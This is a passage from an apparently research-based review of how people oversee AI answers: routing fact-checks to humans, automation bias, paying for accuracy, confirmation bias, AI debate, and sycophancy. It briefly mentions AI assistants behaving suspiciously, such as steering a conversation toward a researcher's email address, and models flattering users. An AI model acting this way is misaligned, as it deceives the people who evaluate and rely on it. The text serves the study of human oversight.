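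The bonus's design may also have weakened its effect. An evaluator who gave six verdicts needed five correct ones. Someone who is right two-thirds of the time would reach that by chance in about 35% of sessions. If hard work raised their accuracy to three-quarters, a larger improvement than any bonus group showed, they would reach it in 53%. The extra effort would raise their expected bonus by less than a fifth of an hour's pay, and accuracy above 80% would earn them nothing more.

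Even the group without a bonus had time, an hourly wage, an explanation of why the task mattered and a request to work carefully. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus adds little for people who already have these, but not that it would fail with contractors who have to hurry or people who click at random.

### How accuracy reached 91.3%

To combine the best form of help with routing, Jain and colleagues needed more verdicts per sentence than the second round had provided, so they ran the quotations condition again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. Individual evaluators were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority of about six verdicts was right on 84.5%. When these majority verdicts replaced the AI's on those sentences, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%.

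Combining the AI's verdicts with the evaluators' was 3.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone, although the evaluators' verdicts counted on only 280 sentences, less than 15% of the total. The AI decided the other 1,638 and, by calculation from the published figures, got about 125 of them wrong. The evaluators' majority got about 43 wrong. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were therefore ones the AI made with some confidence. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

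Jain and colleagues compare 91.3% with the 89.3% from routing to people without help, and credit the two extra points to the quotations. But the 89.3% came from the first round, when the evaluators were new to the study. Many of the evaluators behind the 91.3% may have done the task before, and that group also gave more verdicts per sentence. No group worked without help at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of experience. Jain and colleagues mention practice as a possible reason for the high score.

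### When help stopped helping

A third round included an unassisted group alongside the assisted ones. It again covered all 1,918 sentences and allowed earlier participants to return. Individual evaluators without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the second round and slightly less than 74.1% for the second-round evaluators who had quotations.

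Quotations no longer made a clear difference. The AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, now did harm overall, lowering accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. After routing, the results for the whole set were:

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Verdicts per sentence | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no help | 5.3 | 89.3% |
| Repeat run, quotations | 6.4 | 91.3% |
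| Third round, no help | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Third round, quotations | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Third round, full report without confidence | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Third round, full report with confidence | 3.6 | 88.9% |

The third round is the fairest test of quotations combined with routing, because all four groups worked under the same conditions and gave the same number of verdicts. Quotations added 0.2 points. That group of evaluators did reach 91.3%, but much of the lead over 89.3% probably came from experience and from having more verdicts to combine.

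Routing itself did much better, beating the AI's 87.7% with every group in the table. The best threshold was never above 0.75. The researchers also tried varying the kind of help with the AI's confidence, but this did no better than using one kind throughout.

Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unassisted accuracy to practice on this task and on similar ones that other teams had run. The gain of 7.6 points across the whole set is large, and the paper describes no feedback on evaluators' verdicts that could have taught them what they were getting wrong. (It also gives two figures for the first round's majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix, so the improvement to 85.8% could be about five points or only one. The individual scores are a safer guide.)

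Practice is not the only possible explanation. People who came back for more fact-checking may have been good at it from the start. Every round also drew from the same set of sentences, so some evaluators may have checked a sentence they had seen before, perhaps with the AI's quotations about it. That would also help explain why showing the quotations again added so little.

Evaluators may also simply have worked more slowly. The appendix compares time per sentence only among the second-round and bonus groups, so it doesn't show whether they did. The researchers recruited for 800 hours of rating in the first round and another 800 for each group in the third, yet the third-round analysis uses about a third fewer verdicts per sentence. Slower work could explain the drop, but the evidence is weak because the researchers discarded surplus verdicts to give all four groups the same number. If evaluators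 did slow down, some of their apparent skill was effort. Effort is unlikely to explain all of it, since the evaluators with a bonus also slowed down and barely improved.

### Routing with a newer model

The chatbot that produced the 1,918 sentences dates from 2023 and 2024, and the AI fact-checker is about as old. As AI improves, people should do better than it on fewer sentences, and finding those sentences should matter more. Some of the researchers behind this work have since left Google DeepMind to found a nonprofit, Sampura Research. In their announcement, *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, they predict that people will have strengths that AI lacks "for many years to come".

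Jain also directed a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 1,886 questions came from nine collections. Some required a web search, others tested graduate-level science or comprehension of long stories, and those in three collections asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The 420 evaluators had experience rating AI but were not experts in these subjects.

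Routing hardly helped. Xu and colleagues set aside one collection on which the AI was almost perfect. On the remaining questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the evaluators' majority vote 49.9%, and the two combined 69.3%. The study was far too small to tell a gain of 0.4 points from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits how much any routing method could add to the AI's accuracy.

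The questions that needed a web search, the collection most like fact-checking, gave a result closer to the earlier one. Routing raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same gain as in the first round at Google DeepMind, although this gain amounts to three questions out of 180. The ones that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple questions that a direct search could answer.

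Xu and colleagues also showed evaluators the AI's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, for the questions on which its confidence was lowest. When the AI's answer was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time, and their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a rise that may be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the evaluators did no worse than people without help. Jain and colleagues had found that the full report did harm, and this study did not find the same effect, perhaps because unassisted people got so few of these questions right.

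In two of the three collections about suspicious behaviour, people and the AI often made different mistakes, so there was more to gain from combining them. For instance, people noticed an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. But across the three collections, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence couldn't be used to decide which cases to send to a person.

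## Does paying for accuracy make people reject wrong AI answers?

In several experiments, people rejected more wrong AI answers when money depended on being right, though they still accepted many. But in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a bonus hardly changed accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, since many adults can solve a maze or a short puzzle if they try, while a fact-checker can try hard and still misread the evidence. The experiments also paid different amounts in different ways, and only some told people whether they had been right, which could explain the difference too.

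### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Before people consulted chatbots, psychologists working with NASA studied how people use automated aids in aircraft. In *Automation*, Skitka distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

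In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

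Checking took only a glance at a gauge, so most of these errors probably came from not looking, or from looking and trusting the aid anyway. People might make fewer such errors if they expected to answer for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 and found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) compare that result with their own in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

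Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly simulated routes, and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. But a careful person may both feel more responsible and check more, so these comparisons don't show that the feeling caused the checking. Professional pilots may also have felt accountable already, in which case imposing accountability would add little.

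In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Telling people they are responsible may not be enough, though. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on an AI hiring tool in which stressing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help.

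### Weighing effort against reward

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford proposed that people decide how to use an AI by weighing effort against benefit. Following the AI is easy, but its answer is sometimes wrong. People will make the effort to work out the answer themselves only if being right matters enough to them. If so, a larger reward for accuracy should make people follow wrong advice less often.

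Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a payment experiment in which 114 crowd workers had to find which of four exits led out of a large maze, with an AI suggestion that was right about 80% of the time. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents.

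Everyone worked at both rates, so the difference may partly reflect workers putting in less effort when the reward was one cent. The study had no group without a bonus for comparison. Half the workers also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so they could notice where it went through a wall. Showing the route made a bigger difference than multiplying the reward by fifty.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

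Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. The obvious answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. People can check the obvious answer with simple addition, without an outside source.

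Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They over-relied on it, since they did worse on the puzzles it got wrong than people who didn't have it. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. People with access were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%).

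The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the assistant slightly less often than the others (50% of the time against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). If people rely on AI to save effort, they should have relied on it more when the time limit made thinking harder. But typing a question to a chatbot takes time too, so the limit may have discouraged both thinking and asking.

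The third experiment, which had 450 participants, introduced financial incentives. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the assistant.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected by people who asked for them | 20.0% | 42.3% |
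| Right AI answers rejected by people who asked for them | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Rejection of wrong answers more than doubled, while rejection of right answers fell. If participants had only become more suspicious in general, they would have rejected more of both. They became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by sensitivity in signal detection theory, which rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

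People given the bonus and feedback had also become much better at solving the puzzles themselves, as the last row shows, which complicates the result. When the AI was wrong, they solved about 19 percentage points fewer puzzles than they did with no AI, compared with about 12 points fewer for people without the bonus and feedback. The difference may be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but nothing here suggests that a wrong assistant did less damage to people who were paid, even though they rejected more of its errors.

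Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement each one caused. Feedback could have worked without the money, because it would have taught people that the assistant was unreliable and that the obvious answer was often wrong. The second lesson would help them on the puzzle they solved alone. One way to isolate the effect of the money would be to compare answers to the first puzzle, before anyone had received feedback.

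The feedback was also unusually informative because the assistant was wrong about half the time. If an AI is wrong once in twenty answers, most feedback will show people that they were right to follow it.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tested paying for accuracy without giving feedback, in experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a small AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always say they didn't know.

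In the first two experiments, which had no bonus, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table gives the share of all questions that people answered correctly.

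| How people received the AI's answer and the payment rule | Without AI, unpaid → paid | With AI, unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rule explained once | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| AI on request, rule repeated at every question | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| AI shown automatically, rule repeated at every question | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Payment raised the accuracy of people using AI in every experiment, but never close to the level that people reached without AI. The paid and unpaid groups received the same advice, so they must have used it differently. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, those who were paid asked for it less often. In the second of these experiments, for example, they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Paid participants also overrode advice they had seen, since payment still improved accuracy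 when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Without AI, payment raised accuracy in the first experiment, though some participants may have looked up the answers; the researchers did not record whether they did. Payment made no difference in the last two experiments, presumably because people can't remember something they never noticed. The gain with AI must therefore have come mainly from people using what they already knew.

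A rough calculation shows how much more often paid participants relied on their own judgment. Suppose the AI was always wrong and people who relied on themselves did as well as the group without AI. To reach 11% correct, unpaid participants in the second experiment would have had to rely on themselves for about 40% of the questions, and paid participants for about 60%. The true shares were probably lower, because people are more likely to trust themselves on questions they can answer.

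Paid participants with AI would have done better financially by declining more questions than they did. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so answering made sense only when the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, these participants got 16% of the questions right and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. Paid participants without AI lost about 3 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

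Either confidence or carelessness could lead people to accept such a loss. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for paid participants without AI. Someone who feels three-quarters sure has no financial reason to decline, so a penalty for errors can do little about the ones they don't suspect.

Since the AI was almost always wrong, people could improve just by ignoring it. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment made anyone better at recognising which answers to reject. Evaluators who ignored a generally accurate AI would do worse.

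### A reward for thinking independently

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary payment for accuracy gives people a reason to follow the AI even when they would do better alone. A correct answer earns the same whether they worked it out or copied it, and copying takes no effort. A rational person therefore accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − *e* / (*r* + *l*)

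where *e* is the effort of working out the answer, expressed in money, *r* is the reward for being right and *l* is the loss for being wrong.

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time on their own, would give up one cent to avoid the effort, and earns six cents for a correct answer with no penalty for errors. The last term, effort divided by reward, is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. This person does better by following any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. Raising the reward to 18 cents moves that threshold to about 74%. Higher rewards bring the threshold closer to the person's own 80% accuracy, but it stays below 80% because they would always give up something to avoid the effort.

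Holstein and colleagues proposed an extra reward for people who work out the right answer themselves. People lose the reason to copy the AI's answer if this reward equals the cost of their effort divided by their chance of success, which is 1.25 cents in this example.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen the answer themselves. For the third group, the bonus was 6p when the AI's confidence was low and nothing when it was high. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group.

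| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Changing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepted on images where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI accepted on images where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer less often, but the biggest drops came on images where the AI was more accurate than they were. The changing bonus limited this side effect, and people who could earn it did better on the images where their own judgement was most useful.

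Participants could game the fixed bonus by choosing to answer for themselves, entering the answer the AI had just shown them and collecting the extra 3p. They entered the AI's answer this way 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% under ordinary pay and 31.8% with the changing bonus. Some of those matches were honest, because a person who identifies an image correctly will agree with the AI whenever it is right. But in written comments, some participants said they had answered for themselves just to get the bonus.

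The gains in accuracy are less certain than the change in behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall gain from the changing bonus was highly significant, using a test that gave more weight to participants with more precise scores. But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people could not distinguish from chance. The larger gain of 0.25 standard deviations, on images where people usually do better, would not pass such a test either. The changing bonus also slowed people down to an average of 23.6 images in the five minutes, compared with 25.4 under ordinary pay, so they probably gave no more correct answers overall.

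### More at stake, and more errors

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes made people follow wrong AI advice more often. In the experiment, 52 participants looked at images of invented creatures made of blocks and diagnosed a disease if they saw at least two of its symptoms. They judged the images first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 images.

Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. Johnson told the other group that the disease was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and that their £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%.

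With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each image but made more errors on images the AI got wrong. When participants had been right on their own and the AI then disagreed, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the high-stakes group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer were more likely to keep a right answer. Johnson concludes that people in the high-stakes group who deliberated longer deferred to the AI more, but the published estimates suggest only that extra time no longer helped them keep a right answer.

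Johnson suggests that, under pressure, people who couldn't verify their own diagnosis deferred to the AI. That seems plausible for an unfamiliar and difficult task, but the experiment was small and changed the money, the accuracy target and the seriousness of the disease at the same time. The 90% target may itself have made people doubt that their own judgement was good enough.

### Does payment work best when people could answer alone?

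In the model of effort and skill, payment mainly raises how often people check (*c*). More checking helps only to the extent that people catch more errors by checking (*d*) than by glancing (*g*). People who could find the answer alone should usually have a high *d*, so payment should help them most.

It helps to allow for lucky guesses when comparing tasks. A fact-checker choosing between two verdicts would be right half the time by guessing, so the 67.3% accuracy of those without help or a bonus implies that they knew the answer only about 35% of the time. People solving mazes alone in Vasconcelos and colleagues' pilot studies had four exits to choose from and were right 83.5% of the time, which implies that they knew the answer about 78% of the time. The pilots included easier mazes than the payment experiment did. Guessing is unlikely to help much with the puzzles or the film questions,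 which had no list of answers to choose from.

| Task | Could answer alone | What the money depended on | Response to wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | About 78% | Each maze | People followed fewer |
| Puzzles | 42% | Each puzzle, with feedback | Rejection rose from 20% to 42% |
| Fact-checking | About 35% | At least 80% correct in a session | No clear reduction in over-reliance |
| Film details | 27–28% | Each question, with losses for errors | Correct answers rose by 5 to 7 points |

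The first three rows fit the prediction. Payment also helped on the film questions, even though people knew the fewest answers there. This is consistent with the model, in which the effect depends on the gap between *d* and *g*. Someone who followed the AI on a film question was almost certain to be wrong, so relying on even a poor memory was an improvement.

The fact-checking result is harder to reconcile with the model. When the AI was wrong, evaluators who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than people without help, so they could have done better in those cases by trusting themselves more. Participants in the film experiments did trust themselves more when they were paid. The bonus did not have that effect on the fact-checkers, perhaps because their AI, unlike the one in the film experiments, was usually right.

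The form of payment is another possible explanation, and it fits the results at least as well as skill does. In the maze, puzzle and film experiments, participants' pay depended on each answer. The fact-checkers and Johnson's participants had to reach an accuracy target over many answers, so no single answer clearly affected what they earned. Payment reduced acceptance of wrong answers in all three experiments that paid per answer, but in neither of the two that set a target.

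When and how often people see the payment rule may also matter. In the film experiment that explained the rule only once, payment narrowed the gap between people with and without AI from 18 points to 16. When the rule appeared at every question, the gap narrowed from 17 points to 11 when the AI was available on request, and from 20 to 13 when its answers appeared automatically. The researchers had also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not explain all of the extra narrowing. Feedback, rather than payment, might also explain the puzzle result, which was the largest rise in rejection among these experiments.

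The size of the reward explains less. Ten cents an answer helped with the film questions, while Johnson's bonus of £4.50 was followed by more errors. But in the maze experiment, 50 cents worked better than one cent, so size can matter when the task and the form of payment stay the same.

Comparing these experiments can't tell us which explanation is right, because they differed in too many ways. A better test would pay people for each AI answer they judged correctly, without giving them feedback, and use questions that similar people had already tried on their own. If skill is what matters, the bonus should improve judgments most on the questions those people usually got right.

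Even a bonus that works is only possible where someone can establish the right answer, at least eventually. An employer who already had reliable labels for every output wouldn't need the evaluator. Employers can instead mix in some outputs with known answers and base the bonus on those, or pay it later, once the outcome is clear. Holstein and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as suitable fields, because organisations there record individual decisions and often learn how they turned out.

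## Do evaluators favour answers they already believe?

Evaluators often favour an answer before checking it. In experiments, people became more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them, and they gave higher ratings to chatbots that agreed with them. Neither result proves bias, because it can be sensible to trust a model that is usually right or to rely on what one already knows, and few of the experiments separate bias from sensible judgement.

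### Hope, trust and first answers

Suppose a keen runner is rating a chatbot's answer that running does not damage healthy knees. The runner may favour the answer because they want it to be true (motivated reasoning), because the chatbot has usually been right, or because they already believed it and are reluctant to change their mind. Hiding the source of the answer would remove only the effect of the runner's trust in the chatbot.

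Trust in the chatbot and attachment to an earlier opinion both involve belief, so either can lead to confirmation bias. Belief is hard to separate from hope outside the laboratory. For example, the partisans who accepted more headlines that suited their own party may have both wanted and expected the stories to be true.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied trust in the model. In earlier research, people with a chatbot's help had outscored the chatbot, perhaps because they answered what they knew and deferred to it on the rest. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants had no obvious reason to hope for one answer over the other.

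In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They answered each question and rated their confidence, questioned GPT-3.5, then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants could not use outside sources, so they could check the model's claims only against its other claims and their own knowledge.

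Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% accuracy of the model's direct answers.

The model's direct answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right (37.5%). They got about 82% of the other questions right (by calculation), where copying the model would have given 100%. Compared with copying the model throughout, they gained about 9 percentage points by answering differently when it was wrong and lost about 13 by answering differently when it was right.

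Participants caught an error in only some of those 72 cases. In 20, the model's earlier direct answer was wrong, but its replies during the conversation supported the right one. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model whose errors are consistent.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, and then followed the model less than the other participants did. An average shift would take someone from 53% confidence in the model's answer to about 77% in this group, compared with 85% in the group without the arguments. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments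 and 69% without, a difference that may be due to chance. The model was wrong on one question in four, so help that works only on those questions cannot raise overall accuracy much.

The researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. This was a poor test of whether payment matters, because the bonus did not depend directly on correct answers. Participants earned it only if another AI, by imitating how they questioned the model, improved its accuracy on 72 similar questions by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

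### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their confidence before and after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final verdict. Half of the freelancers also received research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

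Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. Ten other people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread among people who saw its answers suggests that they mostly followed it.

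Online research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers on average, though by less than it increased their confidence in correct ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote some participants' reasons in a shorter version of the paper. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

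The research questions GPT-4 suggested may have been too weak to help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But confidence in wrong answers also rose among people who never saw these suggestions.

The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of their fee. In the maze, puzzle and film experiments, paying people for each answer had made them accept fewer wrong ones. Here, people without the research questions averaged 74% before and after the researchers introduced the bonus, and confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. The researchers changed other instructions at the same time and did not assign the bonus at random, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that paying for each answer is enough on hard questions.

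### When is it reasonable to trust the model?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. To judge whether they are right, it helps to work out what an unbiased person would do. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that a person working alone is right with probability *p*, that a model is right with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the model is right is

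*m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)]

People in the first experiment were right about 55% of the time (*p*), and the model was right 75% of the time (*m*). When they disagreed, the model therefore had a 71% chance of being right, so people had good reason to follow it. For a specialist who was right 80% of the time, that chance would fall to 43%, and the specialist should usually keep their own answer.

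The formula doesn't explain why research made people more confident in wrong answers. Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the search was likely to expose an error. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes one wrong answer in ten and never discredits a right one. After a search that finds nothing, confidence should rise from 75% to about 77%. Confidence in the exposed errors should fall to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 69%.

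Now suppose the person believes that their search would expose eight in ten errors, when it really exposes one in ten. If they find nothing, they will be 94% confident in the answer, and their average confidence in wrong answers will rise to 84%. This rise comes only from overestimating their own research, since they have neither favoured the model's answer nor ignored any evidence against it.

On average, research should lower people's confidence in wrong answers if they interpret what they find correctly. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that participants misread the evidence, but confirmation bias is only one possible reason. They may also have overestimated how much their searches proved, as the participant who found nothing to dispute the AI's answer may have done. Misleading sources may also have contributed, since only 12 questions had wrong AI answers and a web page that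 misleads a model may mislead a person too.

### Judges with views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who were more likely to have opinions of their own. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recorded a first answer, then either questioned a single AI adviser or watched two AIs argue opposite sides and questioned them. The researchers chose the single adviser's side at random, so it argued for the truth about half the time.

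Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The single adviser lowered accuracy among mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised it among sceptical judges from 59% to 64%. Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven percentage points.

Rahman and colleagues also sorted the sessions with a single adviser by whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. Their figures show how often judges ended on the adviser's side:

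| Single adviser's position | Sessions | Judge ended on the adviser's side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge, and was right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Agreed with the judge, and was wrong | 90 | 81.1% |
| Disagreed with the judge, and was right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Disagreed with the judge, and was wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

Judges abandoned their first answer in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right in only 37% of those sessions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but if anything, the judges gave their own first answers too little weight. They may not have known how unreliable the adviser was, and if they expected it to be right most of the time, they had good reason to switch.

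The judges were still more likely to side with an adviser who agreed with them, and the difference was larger when the adviser was wrong (81.1% against 50.7%). They may have been sticking to their first answer or relying on what they knew. Those who resisted a wrong adviser had started with the right answer, and many presumably had a reason for it.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people favour claims they want to be true. The researchers grouped people by their general views on the pandemic, but the main results do not separate claims a group would welcome from those it would dislike. For example, someone who believes in masks has no clear reason to hope either that cloth masks work worse than surgical ones or that they don't.

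Debate also had a built-in advantage, because one side always argued for the truth, whereas the single adviser did so only about half the time. A model that argues for its own best answer would be harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method using human judges had beaten a leading model arguing this way. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, reading a debate did not help evaluators, though they could not question the debaters.

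### Do people prefer chatbots that agree with them?

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. To investigate its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

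In a second test, crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected a user's misconception and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so the test measures whether a convincing falsehood can fool an outsider, not whether people favour their own beliefs.

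Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. They examined the collection Sharma and colleagues had used and two others. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

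| Users' claims | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that human ratings generally train models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. These voters usually write their own prompts, so the claims may often have been their own, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers played the part of a user. This fits the idea that people reward agreement more when the belief is theirs. But the collections differ in many other ways, and the two answers in the arena usually came from different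 models.

In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated it 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and came away surer that they had been right. The two groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

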